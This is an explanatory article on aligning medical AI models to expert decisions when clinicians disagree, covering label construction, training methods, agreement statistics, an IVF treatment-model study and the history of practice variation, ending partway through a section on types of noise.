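# Aligning a model to expert decisions when experts disagree

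## What does it mean to align a model to expert decisions?

AI alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, or what is good for them. It has a technical side (how to train a system toward a goal) and a normative side (which goal to choose). In specialised work, developers often settle the normative side quickly by taking expert decisions as the goal. They collect decisions that experts made in past cases, train a model to reach the same ones, and report how often it does. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where hospitals keep detailed records of what their clinicians chose.

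A model of this kind takes in facts about a patient, such as age, test results and medical history, and outputs a treatment. It scores a point if that treatment matches the recorded decision, which is the clinician's own choice for that patient in the health record. But another clinician might have chosen differently. Differences in care are called warranted variation when they follow from the patient's illness, the patient's wishes or sound evidence, and unwarranted variation when they do not. The record alone seldom shows which kind a difference is.

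### How a decision becomes ground truth

Turning an expert's decision into a training label requires judgment. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, started from the records of 950 adults with colon cancer at the University of California, San Francisco. They extracted each patient's first-line treatment plan and the oncologist's reasons for it from the notes, then used the oncologist's plan as the answer key for that patient's case.

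Sometimes the data doesn't record what the experts decided. In *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026) used data on 78 critically ill children in Dallas. ECMO is a machine that supports a failing heart or failing lungs, and clinicians adjust it continually. The data included readings but did not explicitly log the adjustments, so the researchers inferred them from changes in the readings. They used the label "increase" if the oxygen pressure in a child's arteries rose by more than 25 mmHg from one hour to the next, "decrease" if it fell by more than 25 mmHg, and "same" otherwise. Physicians set similar thresholds for carbon dioxide pressure, oxygen saturation and the concentration of oxygen supplied. Clinicians directly control only the oxygen concentration. The other three are measurements of the child's blood,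 so a child who improved unaided could be labeled as if a clinician had acted.

Developers call the labels ground truth, meaning the answers they treat as correct when they train or score a model, whether or not those answers are correct. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) traces the phrase to remote sensing in the 1960s, where it could mean a measurement taken at ground level, as opposed to an interpretation of data gathered from a distance. For a treatment decision, there is nothing comparable to measure. The record shows what one clinician judged best, or at least what that clinician did.

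Experts disagree with one another, and with themselves when they see the same case twice. So an expert is neither an oracle, who is always right, nor a sensor, who registers facts neutrally, although according to Högberg and colleagues developers generally assume one or the other. Labels also lose information permanently. In one widely used mushroom dataset, species of unknown edibility were labelled "poisonous", and later users cannot tell which ones they were.

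In medicine, that loss concerns borderline cases. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, describes how experienced specialists classifying bone marrow cells disagree about what counts as a plasma cell. If one annotator labels the cells, the model learns that annotator's version of the standard. A majority vote hides that a cell was borderline. An accuracy of 94% against such labels is a real result, but as Gitau points out, it does not mean that the model is right about the patient's marrow 94% of the time. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, call the ground truth "shifting" because it changes with the choice of expert.

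### Three ways of training on decisions

The simplest method is imitation training, also called supervised fine-tuning. Developers give the model a patient's details followed by the recorded decision, and adjust the model so that it assigns that decision a higher probability. Over a whole dataset, training maximises the sum of log P(decision | patient), where P is the probability the model gives to what the clinician chose. The data contain only one answer per patient, with no indication of whether the alternatives were nearly as good or dangerous.

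Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same case, one marked as better. The model learns to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that this teaches the model what a better response looks like, whereas imitation gives it a specific response to learn. The pairs usually come from people who compare two answers. A developer who has only records of expert decisions can instead mark the recorded decision as better and the model's own answer as worse. No expert has compared the two in that case, so the developer is assuming that the recorded decision is better.

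In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to the same case, a scoring rule gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The method has worked especially well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. Lambert describes reinforcement learning with checkable answers as "focused on matching answers". For a treatment plan, the available check is to compare it with what the clinician did.

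Chen and colleagues give a detailed example of such a reward. Their model starts with a one-line summary of the patient, requests further facts from the record, and then recommends a treatment. A second model is given the oncologist's documented plan and reasoning, and scores the first model's information gathering, treatment and reasoning out of five each. The reward is the total divided by 15, minus 0.2 if the model made an invalid request and minus 0.4 if it never reached a recommendation. An exact match with the oncologist's treatment earns the most, but a clinically equivalent alternative can earn substantial credit because, as the researchers say, the documented treatment is not necessarily the only defensible one.

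After training, their fairly small model scored 18.82% higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on this reward. This is good evidence that it had learned to investigate and choose more like the San Francisco oncologists. It doesn't show whether patients would fare better, because the set-up does not simulate what happens to a patient after a different treatment.

All three methods can use the same recorded decision. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, where they trained models on one fertility centre's records. Switching methods changes how the model is trained but does not by itself change what it is trained toward.

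### Three meanings of "aligned with experts"

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) is the standard reference on what a model should be aligned to. It distinguishes six possible goals for an AI system: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and values. Three of these help clarify what alignment with experts could mean.

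*Revealed preferences* are the preferences that a person's behaviour shows. Aligning a model to clinicians' revealed preferences means training it to agree with what experts did, which is what learning from records does by default. This is practical because the data already exist, but Gabriel raises several objections. Many different goals could explain the same behaviour. For example, a surgeon who operates may be following trial evidence, acting out of habit or filling a gap in the operating schedule. Behaviour is also reliable evidence only about situations that people actually meet, so there is little evidence about rare emergencies. People choose badly for many reasons, including ignorance. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so people who have had little come to expect no more. Something similar could happen in a hospital without a particular scanner, whose records would show a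 consistent "preference" for managing without one.

*Informed preferences* are what a person would want if they were rational and fully informed. For clinicians, this means what they would endorse on reflection, with the complete file, the relevant evidence and enough time. A clinician at the end of a crowded shift may record a decision they would revise the next morning. But reflection is harder to observe than behaviour, and inferring what people would have chosen from what they did choose requires a correction from outside the data. Gabriel adds that a rational, fully informed person can still have bad goals.

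*Interests* are what is objectively best for a person. The medical counterpart is what experts are trying to achieve for the patient, such as longer life, less pain or a healthy birth. This part of Gabriel's discussion mostly concerns one person and one AI system, so the person who chooses is also the person whose interests are at stake. In a clinic, the doctor makes or advises on the choice, and the patient lives with the result. A model that perfectly captured a doctor's preferences, even the informed ones, would still serve the patient only as well as those preferences do.

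Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, expresses this gap mathematically. Solving the patient's problem means finding the rule for choosing treatments that gives the highest expected utility, where utility measures how well things go by the patient's own standards. Imitating clinicians means finding the rule closest to theirs, a calculation that doesn't include utility. Suppose the doctors in some community prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, based only on cholesterol levels. A model that imitates them takes no account of whether their patients go on to have heart attacks. Weisenthal does not dismiss imitation, because a model that imitates doctors who followed good evidence may reflect that evidence too, and because departing from standard practice has its own risks.

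Alignment research has moved away from treating behaviour as a sufficient guide to what a model should do. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences can serve as a proxy for people's values but should not be the target. Similarly, recorded decisions are evidence about good care, often the best available, but they can be wrong.

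None of this would matter much if experts agreed and were right. Suppose every qualified clinician would give a patient the same treatment, both in practice and on reflection, and it is the best one for her. A model that copies the record then does what clinicians would endorse and what serves the patient. If the clinicians agree but the treatment does not work, the model matches the record perfectly and the patient gains nothing. If one clinician favours surgery and another medication, the model's single recommendation cannot match both. If surgery is better for this patient, a model that matches the clinician who favours medication recommends the worse treatment. Even if the two treatments are equally good, a score based on matching will count one of them as an error.

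### Measuring agreement

How far experts agree is something researchers can measure. The obvious way is to count the cases in which two of them give the same answer, but some of those matches would occur by luck. Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Suppose two doctors see the same 100 patients, each recommends surgery for half of them, and they agree on 70, so observed agreement is 0.7. If their choices were unrelated, both would recommend surgery for a quarter of the patients (0.5 × 0.5) and both would advise against it for another quarter, so expected agreement is 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which means the doctors achieved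 40% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each answer is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example that also works for the two doctors. If each doctor recommends surgery for 90 of the 100 patients, they would agree on 82 by chance. If they actually agree on 90, kappa is only 0.44, barely more than before, even though they now disagree about 10 patients instead of 30. If both recommend surgery for everyone, kappa is undefined. For this reason, *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, advises researchers to report the plain percentage next to kappa.

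The verbal grades that often accompany kappa also need caution, because different versions of kappa can come with different grading scales, and a lower value can then get a better grade. Sylolypavan and colleagues trained a separate model on the labels of each of 11 intensive-care consultants and compared the models' predictions. Cohen's kappa, averaged over pairs of models, was 0.255, which they call "minimal" agreement. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0.236 on the same predictions, which they call "fair".

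Low agreement between experts weakens any score based on their labels. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that when experts disagree widely, accuracy may not distinguish a real expert from someone who labels at random. High agreement doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct, since experts can agree and be wrong.

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, show that the same agreement rates can be consistent with very different levels of accuracy. They examine HealthBench, a benchmark for health questions in which the model GPT-4.1 grades answers against criteria that clinicians wrote. The benchmark's creators had reported that GPT-4.1 agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other. Kaul and Khurshid took the 5,105 gradings that asked whether an answer was factually accurate, each with a verdict from GPT-4.1 and from two clinicians. All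 three agreed in 3,380 of them. Assuming those shared verdicts were correct, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66.2%, if it was wrong in every remaining case, to 100%, if it was right in all of them. The clinicians' accuracy would be about 88% in the first scenario and 78.5% in the second. The agreement rates are the same in both, and the dataset contains only clinicians' opinions as evidence for choosing between them.

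### The candidate targets

Anyone who trains a model on expert decisions has to choose a target for the model to match. The target can be the decisions of a single expert or centre. It can also be a consensus, meaning one answer that several experts form by vote, statistical weighting, discussion or guideline. A third option is the range of expert opinion, in which case the model shows which treatments experts would choose and how much support each one has. Finally, an outcome-linked target is the decision that researchers estimate would give the patient the best result, whatever the experts chose.

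## What happened when models were trained on one fertility centre's decisions?

Liu and colleagues trained language models on infertility records from a single hospital in Chengdu, China, and measured how often each model reached the recorded decision. Two specialists then compared the answers of two of the models with the original decision, without knowing which was which. The specialists' favourite was not the model that matched the record best on average, and they picked the original decision least often. The team posted the study as a preprint in November 2025. A medical journal published a revised version in September 2026, with more detail about the raters and more caution about interpreting their ratings.

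### Three choices before an IVF cycle

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising eggs outside the body. The patient takes hormones so that several eggs ripen at once, and doctors collect the eggs. Laboratory staff then fertilise them and later transfer an embryo to the womb. The doctor chooses a type of treatment before this starts. In standard IVF, staff put eggs and sperm together in a dish. In intracytoplasmic sperm injection (ICSI), they inject a single sperm into each egg, often because the man has few sperm or his sperm move poorly. Preimplantation genetic testing adds a check of the embryos' genes or chromosomes before transfer.

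The doctor also chooses a stimulation regimen, meaning which drugs the patient takes and when. Stimulation ripens the eggs, but the patient's own hormones can release them before collection. An "antagonist" regimen blocks that release partway through the cycle, while a "long" regimen suppresses the patient's own hormones before stimulation begins.

The last choice is the starting dose of gonadotropin, the hormone that makes the egg-bearing follicles grow. Too little may yield few eggs, and too much can cause ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome, which is occasionally severe. Doctors may follow different rules even for the same drug. Grossi (2026), in *Follitropin Delta Achieves Ongoing Pregnancy in 64% Under Age 35*, reports on two American trials in which patients under 35 started on 12 micrograms a day and older patients on 15. Elsewhere, doctors set the dose of this drug from body weight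 and the level of a hormone that indicates how many eggs remain.

A case from the same hospital shows how the choices depend on each other. *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a couple who both carried a harmful variant of one gene and had lost a pregnancy because of it. Genetic testing could prevent a recurrence. Testing required ICSI, even though the man's sperm was normal, because stray DNA can contaminate the analysis. The woman was 26 and had never had ovarian stimulation, but her hormone level suggested that her ovaries might respond weakly. Her doctors chose an antagonist regimen because it is easy to control and avoids suppressing her own hormones too much. In setting the dose, they had to consider her weight and the need for enough embryos to test. Doctors have almost no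 discretion over ICSI once they choose genetic testing, but they have a good deal over the regimen and the dose.

### Turning the records into training data

The team began with 19,800 records from January 2020 to December 2022 and kept 8,201 after cleaning. About 71% of these patients had standard IVF or a close variant, 18% had some form of ICSI and 11% had genetic testing. The records cover 11 treatment types and 12 regimens. For each patient, the model received nine pieces of information, including age, weight, hormone levels, ultrasound reports and medical history. It had to produce the type of infertility, a diagnosis, the three treatment choices and an explanation of its reasoning.

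The hospital's doctors made the decisions, but ChatGPT-4o wrote the explanations, because paying specialists to write thousands of them would have cost too much. The team gave it the recorded decisions to explain, with six specialist-written examples as a guide. Every explanation in the training data therefore supports the doctor's decision, whether or not it gives the doctor's actual reasons.

In the team's companion study, which tested this way of producing explanations, two physicians rated machine-written reasoning for 200 cases. Giving the model the six curated examples raised the average score for clinical accuracy from 3.85 to 4.18 out of 5. Without them, the model made mistakes, such as concluding that ordinary IVF would do for the couple above because the man's sperm was normal. The ratings support the main study's explanations only indirectly, because a different model, DeepSeek-R1,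 wrote the ones the physicians checked. They also concern whether the reasoning is plausible, not whether the doctor actually reasoned that way.

### Four methods and one reward

All four methods used OpenBioLLM-8B, an open medical language model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The team trained the model by imitation on 6,559 patients and set aside another 821 for testing. The other three methods started from this imitation model.

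Two of the methods involved further training on 1,678 examples, which Liu and colleagues weighted towards rare treatments and cases that the imitation model had got wrong. For direct preference optimisation (DPO), they paired the recorded answer, marked as preferred, with the imitation model's own answer, marked as rejected. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, here five answers to the same case. The last method added no training; they put treatment guidelines into the prompt and told the model to consult them only when unsure, though they acknowledge that language models are poor judges of their own uncertainty.

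The GRPO reward measured agreement with the record:

reward = 0.3 × treatment type + 0.3 × regimen + 0.2 × infertility type + 0.2 × starting dose

Treatment type, regimen and infertility type each count as 1 if they match the record and 0 if they do not. The dose can receive partial credit, because doctors usually adjust it in steps of 25 international units (IU). It counts as 1 if it is within 25 IU of the recorded dose, 0.5 if it is more than 25 but no more than 50 IU away, and 0 otherwise. The team chose the weights on clinical grounds and did not try others.

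Suppose the doctor started a patient on 225 IU with an antagonist regimen. A model that proposes 265 IU but matches the doctor on everything else scores 0.9. A model that matches the dose but proposes a different regimen scores 0.7, however well that regimen would suit the patient. The reward gives partial credit for a similar dose but not for a similar regimen. It also does not score the written reasoning or the diagnosis.

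### How often the models matched the record

Liu and colleagues report these results for the 821 test patients. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of decisions that matched the record, and the last shows the average error in the dose.

| Method | Infertility type | Treatment type | Regimen | Average of the three | Dose error (IU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 92.57 | 73.81 | 63.70 | 76.69 | 43.88 |
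| Guidelines in the prompt | 90.83 | 74.76 | 59.44 | 75.01 | 48.38 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 92.20 | 75.03 | 60.90 | 76.04 | 45.12 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 92.57 | 76.49 | 62.36 | 77.14 | 44.94 |

GRPO has the best average, but its lead over plain imitation is less than half a percentage point. Of the four things it was rewarded for, only treatment type improved. That gain was 2.68 points, and it was no longer statistically significant once the team corrected for multiple comparisons. Infertility type stayed the same, and regimen and dose got slightly worse. The reward did not cover diagnosis, but the share of answers with at least one correct diagnosis rose from 87.45% to 89.40%, as judged by a language model.

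The gains also varied by treatment, with GRPO doing better than imitation on genetic testing but worse on ICSI. The team suspects that the data partly explain this. Semen analysis is central to the choice of ICSI, but it appeared only in the free text of the medical history, while the structured fields mostly described the woman.

No method beat imitation at predicting the regimen. In the preprint, Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because treatment types have fairly clear boundaries, while the choice of regimen can vary with the physician's preference, the patient's hormonal response and her earlier cycles. Several regimens may be valid for the same patient, so a reward for matching the record can penalise a sound alternative.

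This is plausible and follows directly from how the reward works, but the study cannot show how much of the result it explains. Each patient has only one recorded regimen, with no second doctor's choice to compare it with. The imitation model missed the recorded regimen in about 36% of cases, and its choices in those cases may include both good alternatives and plain errors. The argument also applies to imitation training, and the gap between the two methods (1.34 points) is small enough to be due to chance.

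Another explanation is that the models learned which regimen the centre uses most, but little about when its doctors choose others. Their macro F1 scores, which give every regimen equal weight however rare, seem to support this. For regimens, the imitation model scored 7.75 out of 100 and the GRPO model scored 6.87. With 12 regimens, a model that named the same one for every patient and was right 63.7% of the time would score about 6.5. The team noticed that the imitation model predicted antagonist regimens too often. There may have been too few examples of rare regimens to learn from, or the doctors' reasons for choosing them may not be in the data.

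### How two specialists judged the answers

For the second test, two specialists in reproductive medicine each reviewed 100 cases with the same mix of treatments as the test set. The preprint mentions only a panel of physicians, but in the published version Liu and colleagues name the raters as Ying Long and Tian Tang, who both co-wrote the study and work at the centre that supplied the records. The team removed the labels from the answers and shuffled their order.

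The specialists scored the imitation model and the GRPO model from 1 to 5. The imitation model scored slightly higher on all three scales, with 4.21 against 4.09 for the feasibility of the treatment, 4.17 against 4.08 for reasoning, and 4.04 against 3.99 for diagnosis. The preprint reports statistically significant differences in feasibility and reasoning. The published version uses a different test and a stricter correction, and neither difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold (adjusted p = 0.06 and 0.07).

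The two specialists also agreed very little. They gave the same score 41% of the time, whereas two people drawing scores at random from the same pool would have matched about 46% of the time. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.05. The team points out that kappa is a poor guide here because 86% of the scores were a 4 or a 5. Two measures designed for that situation gave 0.26 and 0.32. The specialists were within one point of each other 93.7% of the time, but that is easy when nearly every score is a 3, 4 or 5. Ratings like these are weak evidence for a difference between two models of a tenth of a point.

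The specialists also marked whether each answer contained irrelevant or invented information, which the study calls hallucination. The order reversed on this measure, with rates of 18.5% for imitation and 15% for GRPO. Most of the 67 flagged judgments concerned harmless additions, such as a breast cyst that the patient did not have, but the specialists classed ten as potentially unsafe. The team considers both models unfit for clinical use.

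The specialists then saw three answers for each case, one from each model and one containing the original decision, and voted for the best overall. When they could not decide, the team split the vote between the tied answers. Liu and colleagues report that the imitation model won 51.2% of the votes, the GRPO model 26.2% and the original decision 22.7%. The imitation model's lead over both is larger than expected by chance, but the gap between the GRPO model and the original decision is not.

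Even so, the imitation model's lead over GRPO depends heavily on one specialist, who preferred it 77.5% of the time. The other specialist preferred it only 54% of the time. With a different pair of specialists, the ranking could easily have been less clear.

In the answer containing the original decision, the diagnosis and treatment came from the chart, but ChatGPT-4o had drafted the reasoning from that decision, and two specialists had edited it. This made the three answers more alike in style than a chart note and a model's essay would have been, but it also meant that the vote did not compare a model's reasoning with the treating doctor's. The team thinks the models' answers may still have looked more complete, and it warns against reading the vote as evidence that the models make better decisions than doctors.

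In the published version, Liu and colleagues also checked whether answers that matched the record received higher feasibility scores, and found almost no connection. The imitation model's answers averaged 4.23 for feasibility when the dose was exactly the recorded one and 4.19 when it was not. GRPO's answers averaged 4.07 when the dose matched and 4.10 when it did not. Matching the recorded treatment type or regimen made a difference of at most 0.07 points. The team concludes that the specialists judged each plan as a whole, but the scores were so bunched and inconsistent that they could also hide a real connection. Either way, the match rate, which was the basis for the GRPO reward and most of the automatic scores, is almost no help in identifying which plans these two specialists considered feasible.

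### The order that preference training assumed

In later head-to-head comparisons, specialists favoured the imitation model's answers over the recorded ones 69.3% of the time. This casts doubt on the assumption behind the DPO pairs that the recorded answer was always the better one.

This does not prove that the training pairs were the wrong way round. The team had deliberately filled the training set with cases the imitation model found difficult, while the specialists saw an ordinary mix. The specialists also voted on whole answers, including the reasoning, so an answer could win on its explanation despite recommending a worse treatment. But some pairs look doubtful even by the study's own standard. In 300 training examples, the imitation model's answer had matched the recorded treatment type and regimen, so preference training taught the model to avoid an answer that recommended the recorded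 treatment.

DPO was also fragile. After one pass through the data, the share of answers with at least one correct diagnosis had fallen from 87.45% to 41.29%. After a second pass, the match on treatment type dropped from 75% to 12%. The team attributes this to the overlap in text between the two answers in each pair, which weakens the signal about what makes one better, and to repeated training on a fixed set of preferences, which is known to damage models. The specialists did not review any DPO answers, so it is unknown whether they would have disliked them as much as the automatic scores suggest.

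### One centre's answers

The study used ChatGPT-4o at nearly every stage: to translate the Chinese notes into English, write the explanations for training, draft the reasoning that accompanied the original decisions, and judge whether the models' diagnoses matched the record. A specialist who checked 50 of the translations found one terminology error and nothing that would have affected care. The other uses are harder to check. If ChatGPT-4o tends to explain cases in a certain way, the imitation model will have learned it.

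The study did not examine patient outcomes such as pregnancies, births or complications, so a recorded decision counted as correct whether the treatment succeeded or failed.

The researchers call their labels "single-center ground truth" and accept that other physicians or centres could reasonably choose differently, depending on local protocols, resources and their own approach to treatment. The model's information about each patient also left out her treatment preferences, her state of mind and what she could afford. If a doctor chose a milder regimen because the patient wanted fewer injections, that would be warranted variation, but in the training data it would look the same as a choice made out of habit.

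## How much do doctors differ, and which differences are justified?

The Chengdu records contain one doctor's choice for each patient, so they cannot show how often another doctor would have chosen differently. To find out, researchers mainly either compare how often doctors in different areas use a treatment or give several doctors the same case. Some of the earliest studies of both kinds were about removing children's tonsils.

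### The tonsil problem

In 1927, more than 80,000 British schoolchildren had their tonsils removed. J. Alison Glover compared tonsillectomy rates across England and Wales in a 1938 paper that founded the study of practice variation. *The impact of new evidence on regional variation in paediatric tonsillectomy* (Van Munster, Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues, 2020) reviews this paper and 20 others. In its figures, the highest regional rate for 1932 to 1936 was almost 13 times the lowest.

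Glover found no explanation in overcrowding, poverty, bad housing or climate. Children from well-off families had the operation more often, although they did not get more tonsillitis. *Theory and Measurement in the Study of Medical Practice Variation* (Mercuri, 2013) quotes Glover's conclusion that the pattern "defies any explanation, save that of variations of medical opinion". Some areas had drastically cut the number of operations without bad results, which suggests that many operations elsewhere were unnecessary.

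Many doctors at the time believed that infected tonsils could spread disease through the whole body, but Dwyer-Hemmings (2018), in *'A Wicked Operation'?*, argues that this theory mattered less than the incentives to remove them. Doctors often earned a fee for each operation. School medical inspections brought them more children with apparently diseased tonsils, and the new specialty of ear, nose and throat surgery had grown partly around the procedure.

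Glover compared different children in different places, but in about 1934 the American Child Health Association had successive groups of doctors examine the same children in New York. The paediatrician Harry Bakwin described this in a 1945 article, which *Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence* still quotes as a warning against routine surgery. Time's *Medicine* reported the figures. Of 1,000 eleven-year-olds, 61% had already had their tonsils removed. Doctors examined the rest and recommended surgery for nearly half. A second group examined the children the first had cleared and also recommended surgery for nearly half. After a third round, only 65 of the 1,000 children had tonsils that the doctors considered sound.

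A steady rate of 45% per round would give almost exactly this result, since 390 × 0.55³ is about 65. If all the doctors had applied the same fixed standard, the second group should have found few children left to operate on. The totals fit two possible explanations, that each group picked out the worst-looking tonsils among the children it saw, whatever their condition, or that decisions about individual children were close to random.

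### From Vermont to the rest of medicine

John Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn revived this research in the United States with *Small area variations in health care delivery* (1973). Using health data on the whole population of Vermont, they found that spending and the use of services differed widely between neighbouring communities. Mahar reports in *Braveheart* that 70% of children in Stowe had lost their tonsils by the age of 15, compared with 20% in Waterbury, ten miles away. Wennberg, who lived close to the line between the two school districts, considered the communities very similar.

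Rates of procedures other than tonsillectomy also vary widely. The New York Review of Books reports that Wennberg found an Iowa man's chance of having prostate surgery by age 85 ranged from 15% to more than 60%, depending on the local hospital market. For hysterectomy, the chance was 20% in one market and 70% in another. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Modus Operandi* (1984), Wennberg told a meeting in Washington that 85% of medical procedures varied more than threefold between regions.

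Comparing the areas with the highest and lowest rates can exaggerate the problem. In a small area, a few extra operations can change the rate a lot, so the extremes are partly due to chance. Van Munster and colleagues cite an English atlas published in 2012, in which rates of children's tonsillectomy varied sixfold. Leaving out the highest and lowest rates reduced this to 2.9-fold, still a big difference for a common operation within one national health service.

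Van Munster and colleagues expected that stricter rules about whom to operate on would have narrowed the gaps. Since 1984, doctors have had widely accepted criteria for severe tonsillitis, such as seven or more episodes in the past year, and guidelines in several countries use them. The review found no evidence that these criteria had reduced variation, although only the earliest studies reported differences of more than tenfold. The 21 studies are weak evidence for any trend, because they cover 12 countries and many did not adjust for age and sex.

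Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026) write that researchers have documented unwarranted variation in nearly every field of medicine, and that decades of efforts to standardise care have not eliminated it. In audits that compared medical records with guidelines, McGlynn and colleagues (2003) found that American adults received about 55% of recommended care, and Runciman and colleagues (2012) found 57% in Australia. Some of those omissions were probably right for the patient, but it is hard to believe that doctors were right to omit more than 40% of recommended care.

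Doctors at the same hospital also differ. Mercuri studied heart specialists at one busy hospital who chose between medication and a procedure to restore blood flow, and between two such procedures. Their recommendations differed meaningfully even after he adjusted for important clinical characteristics of their patients. A dataset from one centre, like the one from Chengdu, may therefore mix the habits of several doctors.

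### Several doctors, one case

Doctors in two towns may treat at different rates because their patients differ in ways that nobody measured. Giving doctors identical material rules this out. Elmore and colleagues (2015), cited in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), did this with breast biopsies. Pathologists reached the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia, a category of abnormal cells on the border between harmless and cancerous. Patients' wishes and hospital resources cannot explain the disagreement, because the pathologists were only classifying what they saw on a slide.

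Written criteria do not always lead doctors to agree. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite field trials that measured how reliably clinicians could apply 23 diagnoses from the DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual. Agreement was very good for some diagnoses and unacceptable for others. Kappa was only 0.28 for major depression, one of the most common.

These studies concern diagnosis. Two doctors who agree on what is wrong with a patient can still disagree about what to do.

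### Three categories of care

Wennberg, who coined the term "unwarranted variation", distinguished categories of care in which variation has different causes and calls for different remedies.

*Effective care* means tests and treatments whose benefits so clearly outweigh their harms that nearly every eligible patient should have them. Regular cholesterol tests for people with diabetes are an example. If one region tests far fewer of these patients than another, the likely problem is underuse.

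*Preference-sensitive care* is care with more than one reasonable option, each with different advantages and drawbacks. A man with early prostate cancer may choose surgery, or he may choose monitoring to avoid the risk of incontinence. Treatment rates can justifiably differ between two places if patients there want different things. The variation is unwarranted if it comes from doctors substituting their own preferences for their patients'.

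*Supply-sensitive care* is mostly about quantity, such as how often patients see a specialist, have a scan or stay in hospital. There is often little evidence about the right amount, so capacity influences how much care patients get. For example, doctors admit more patients where there are more beds.

Whether a developer can use recorded decisions as ground truth depends on the category of care. For effective care, the developer can check the record against strong evidence. To judge whether a preference-sensitive decision was correct, the developer needs to know what the patient wanted. Records of supply-sensitive care partly reflect how many beds were free at the time, and the model's input may not include that information.

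### The missing "right rate"

Sorting actual variation into warranted and unwarranted is much harder than defining the terms. In a 2011 paper reprinted in Mercuri's thesis, Mercuri and Amiram Gafni found 46 articles that used the word "unwarranted" about medical practice variation, but few that explained how to tell which variation was unwarranted. They point out that studies of regional rates implicitly assume there is a right rate of use for a given population. Unless that rate is known, nobody can say which region is wrong. Wennberg's children went to school in Waterbury, where the rate was 20%, compared with 70% in Stowe. He could not tell from those rates whether his children were at risk of too little treatment or the children of Stowe were getting too much.

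Equal rates can mislead too. Suppose two towns each operate on 20 of every 100 children, but one chooses those with the most frequent infections and the other chooses almost at random. Comparing their rates would show no variation. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine describes a related case, in which areas had similar overall rates of surgery but their surgeons performed different kinds of operation.

Mercuri and Gafni also report the criticism that researchers adjust too little for case mix, meaning differences between the patients whom doctors treat. Most studies adjusted for basics such as age, and some for income or how common a disease was, but most left out potentially important characteristics such as the severity of each patient's illness. Researchers then tended to attribute the remaining variation to the doctor's "practice style", although it was only the variation that their data could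 not explain. If one hospital receives sicker patients and nobody measures severity, its doctors will look too eager to treat.

This is a good reason to distrust estimates of how much regional variation doctors cause, but not to conclude that they cause little of it. Case mix cannot explain why pathologists disagree about the same slide, or why a third group of New York doctors still recommended surgery for children whom two earlier groups had judged not to need it.

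The same departure from a guideline can be justified for one patient and not for another. Mercuri ran a pilot study in which 22 emergency doctors read short descriptions of patients for whom a guideline gave a clear answer. Some descriptions included a detail about the patient's social situation. On average, the doctors followed the guideline in 4.5 cases without such a detail and in 3.6 cases with one. Two of the patients had minor head injuries that, according to the guideline, did not need a CT scan. One was a 62-year-old man who lived alone, and the other was a 47-year-old woman who chaired the hospital board. The woman's position doesn't seem to justify a scan, but living alone does seem to justify one for the man, because nobody at home would notice if he got worse.

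In a health record, both decisions could appear simply as a scan ordered for a minor head injury. The pilot was small and the patients were fictional, but real records leave out doctors' reasons in the same way. To tell whether a decision was warranted, a researcher would need to know how ill the patient was, what the patient wanted, what the doctor believed about the options, and which options were available that day. Of these, charts usually cover how ill the patient was best.

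Researchers can better judge whether differences between doctors are justified when they have data on many patients, especially if chance decides which doctor each patient sees. A doctor who treats twice as often as colleagues on the same rota is then unlikely to have had patients who needed treatment twice as often. But researchers can't tell from these averages which of the doctor's patients should have gone untreated, or whether the colleagues treated too few.

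### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, classifies disagreement by its form, without first deciding who is right. It defines "noise" as unwanted variation in judgments that should be the same. For example, the starting doses that several doctors choose for the same patients may vary in this way.

Level noise comes from differences in the doctors' averages. One of them prescribes 20 units more than the others to everybody.

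Pattern noise comes from differences in how doctors respond to particular patients. Two doctors may prescribe the same dose on average, but one gives higher doses to older patients and the other to heavier ones.

Occasion noise is variation in one doctor's decisions about the same case. For example, a doctor picks different doses for the same file on Monday morning and Friday evening, perhaps because of tiredness or the previous patient.

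If the three are independent, their variances add up:

total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

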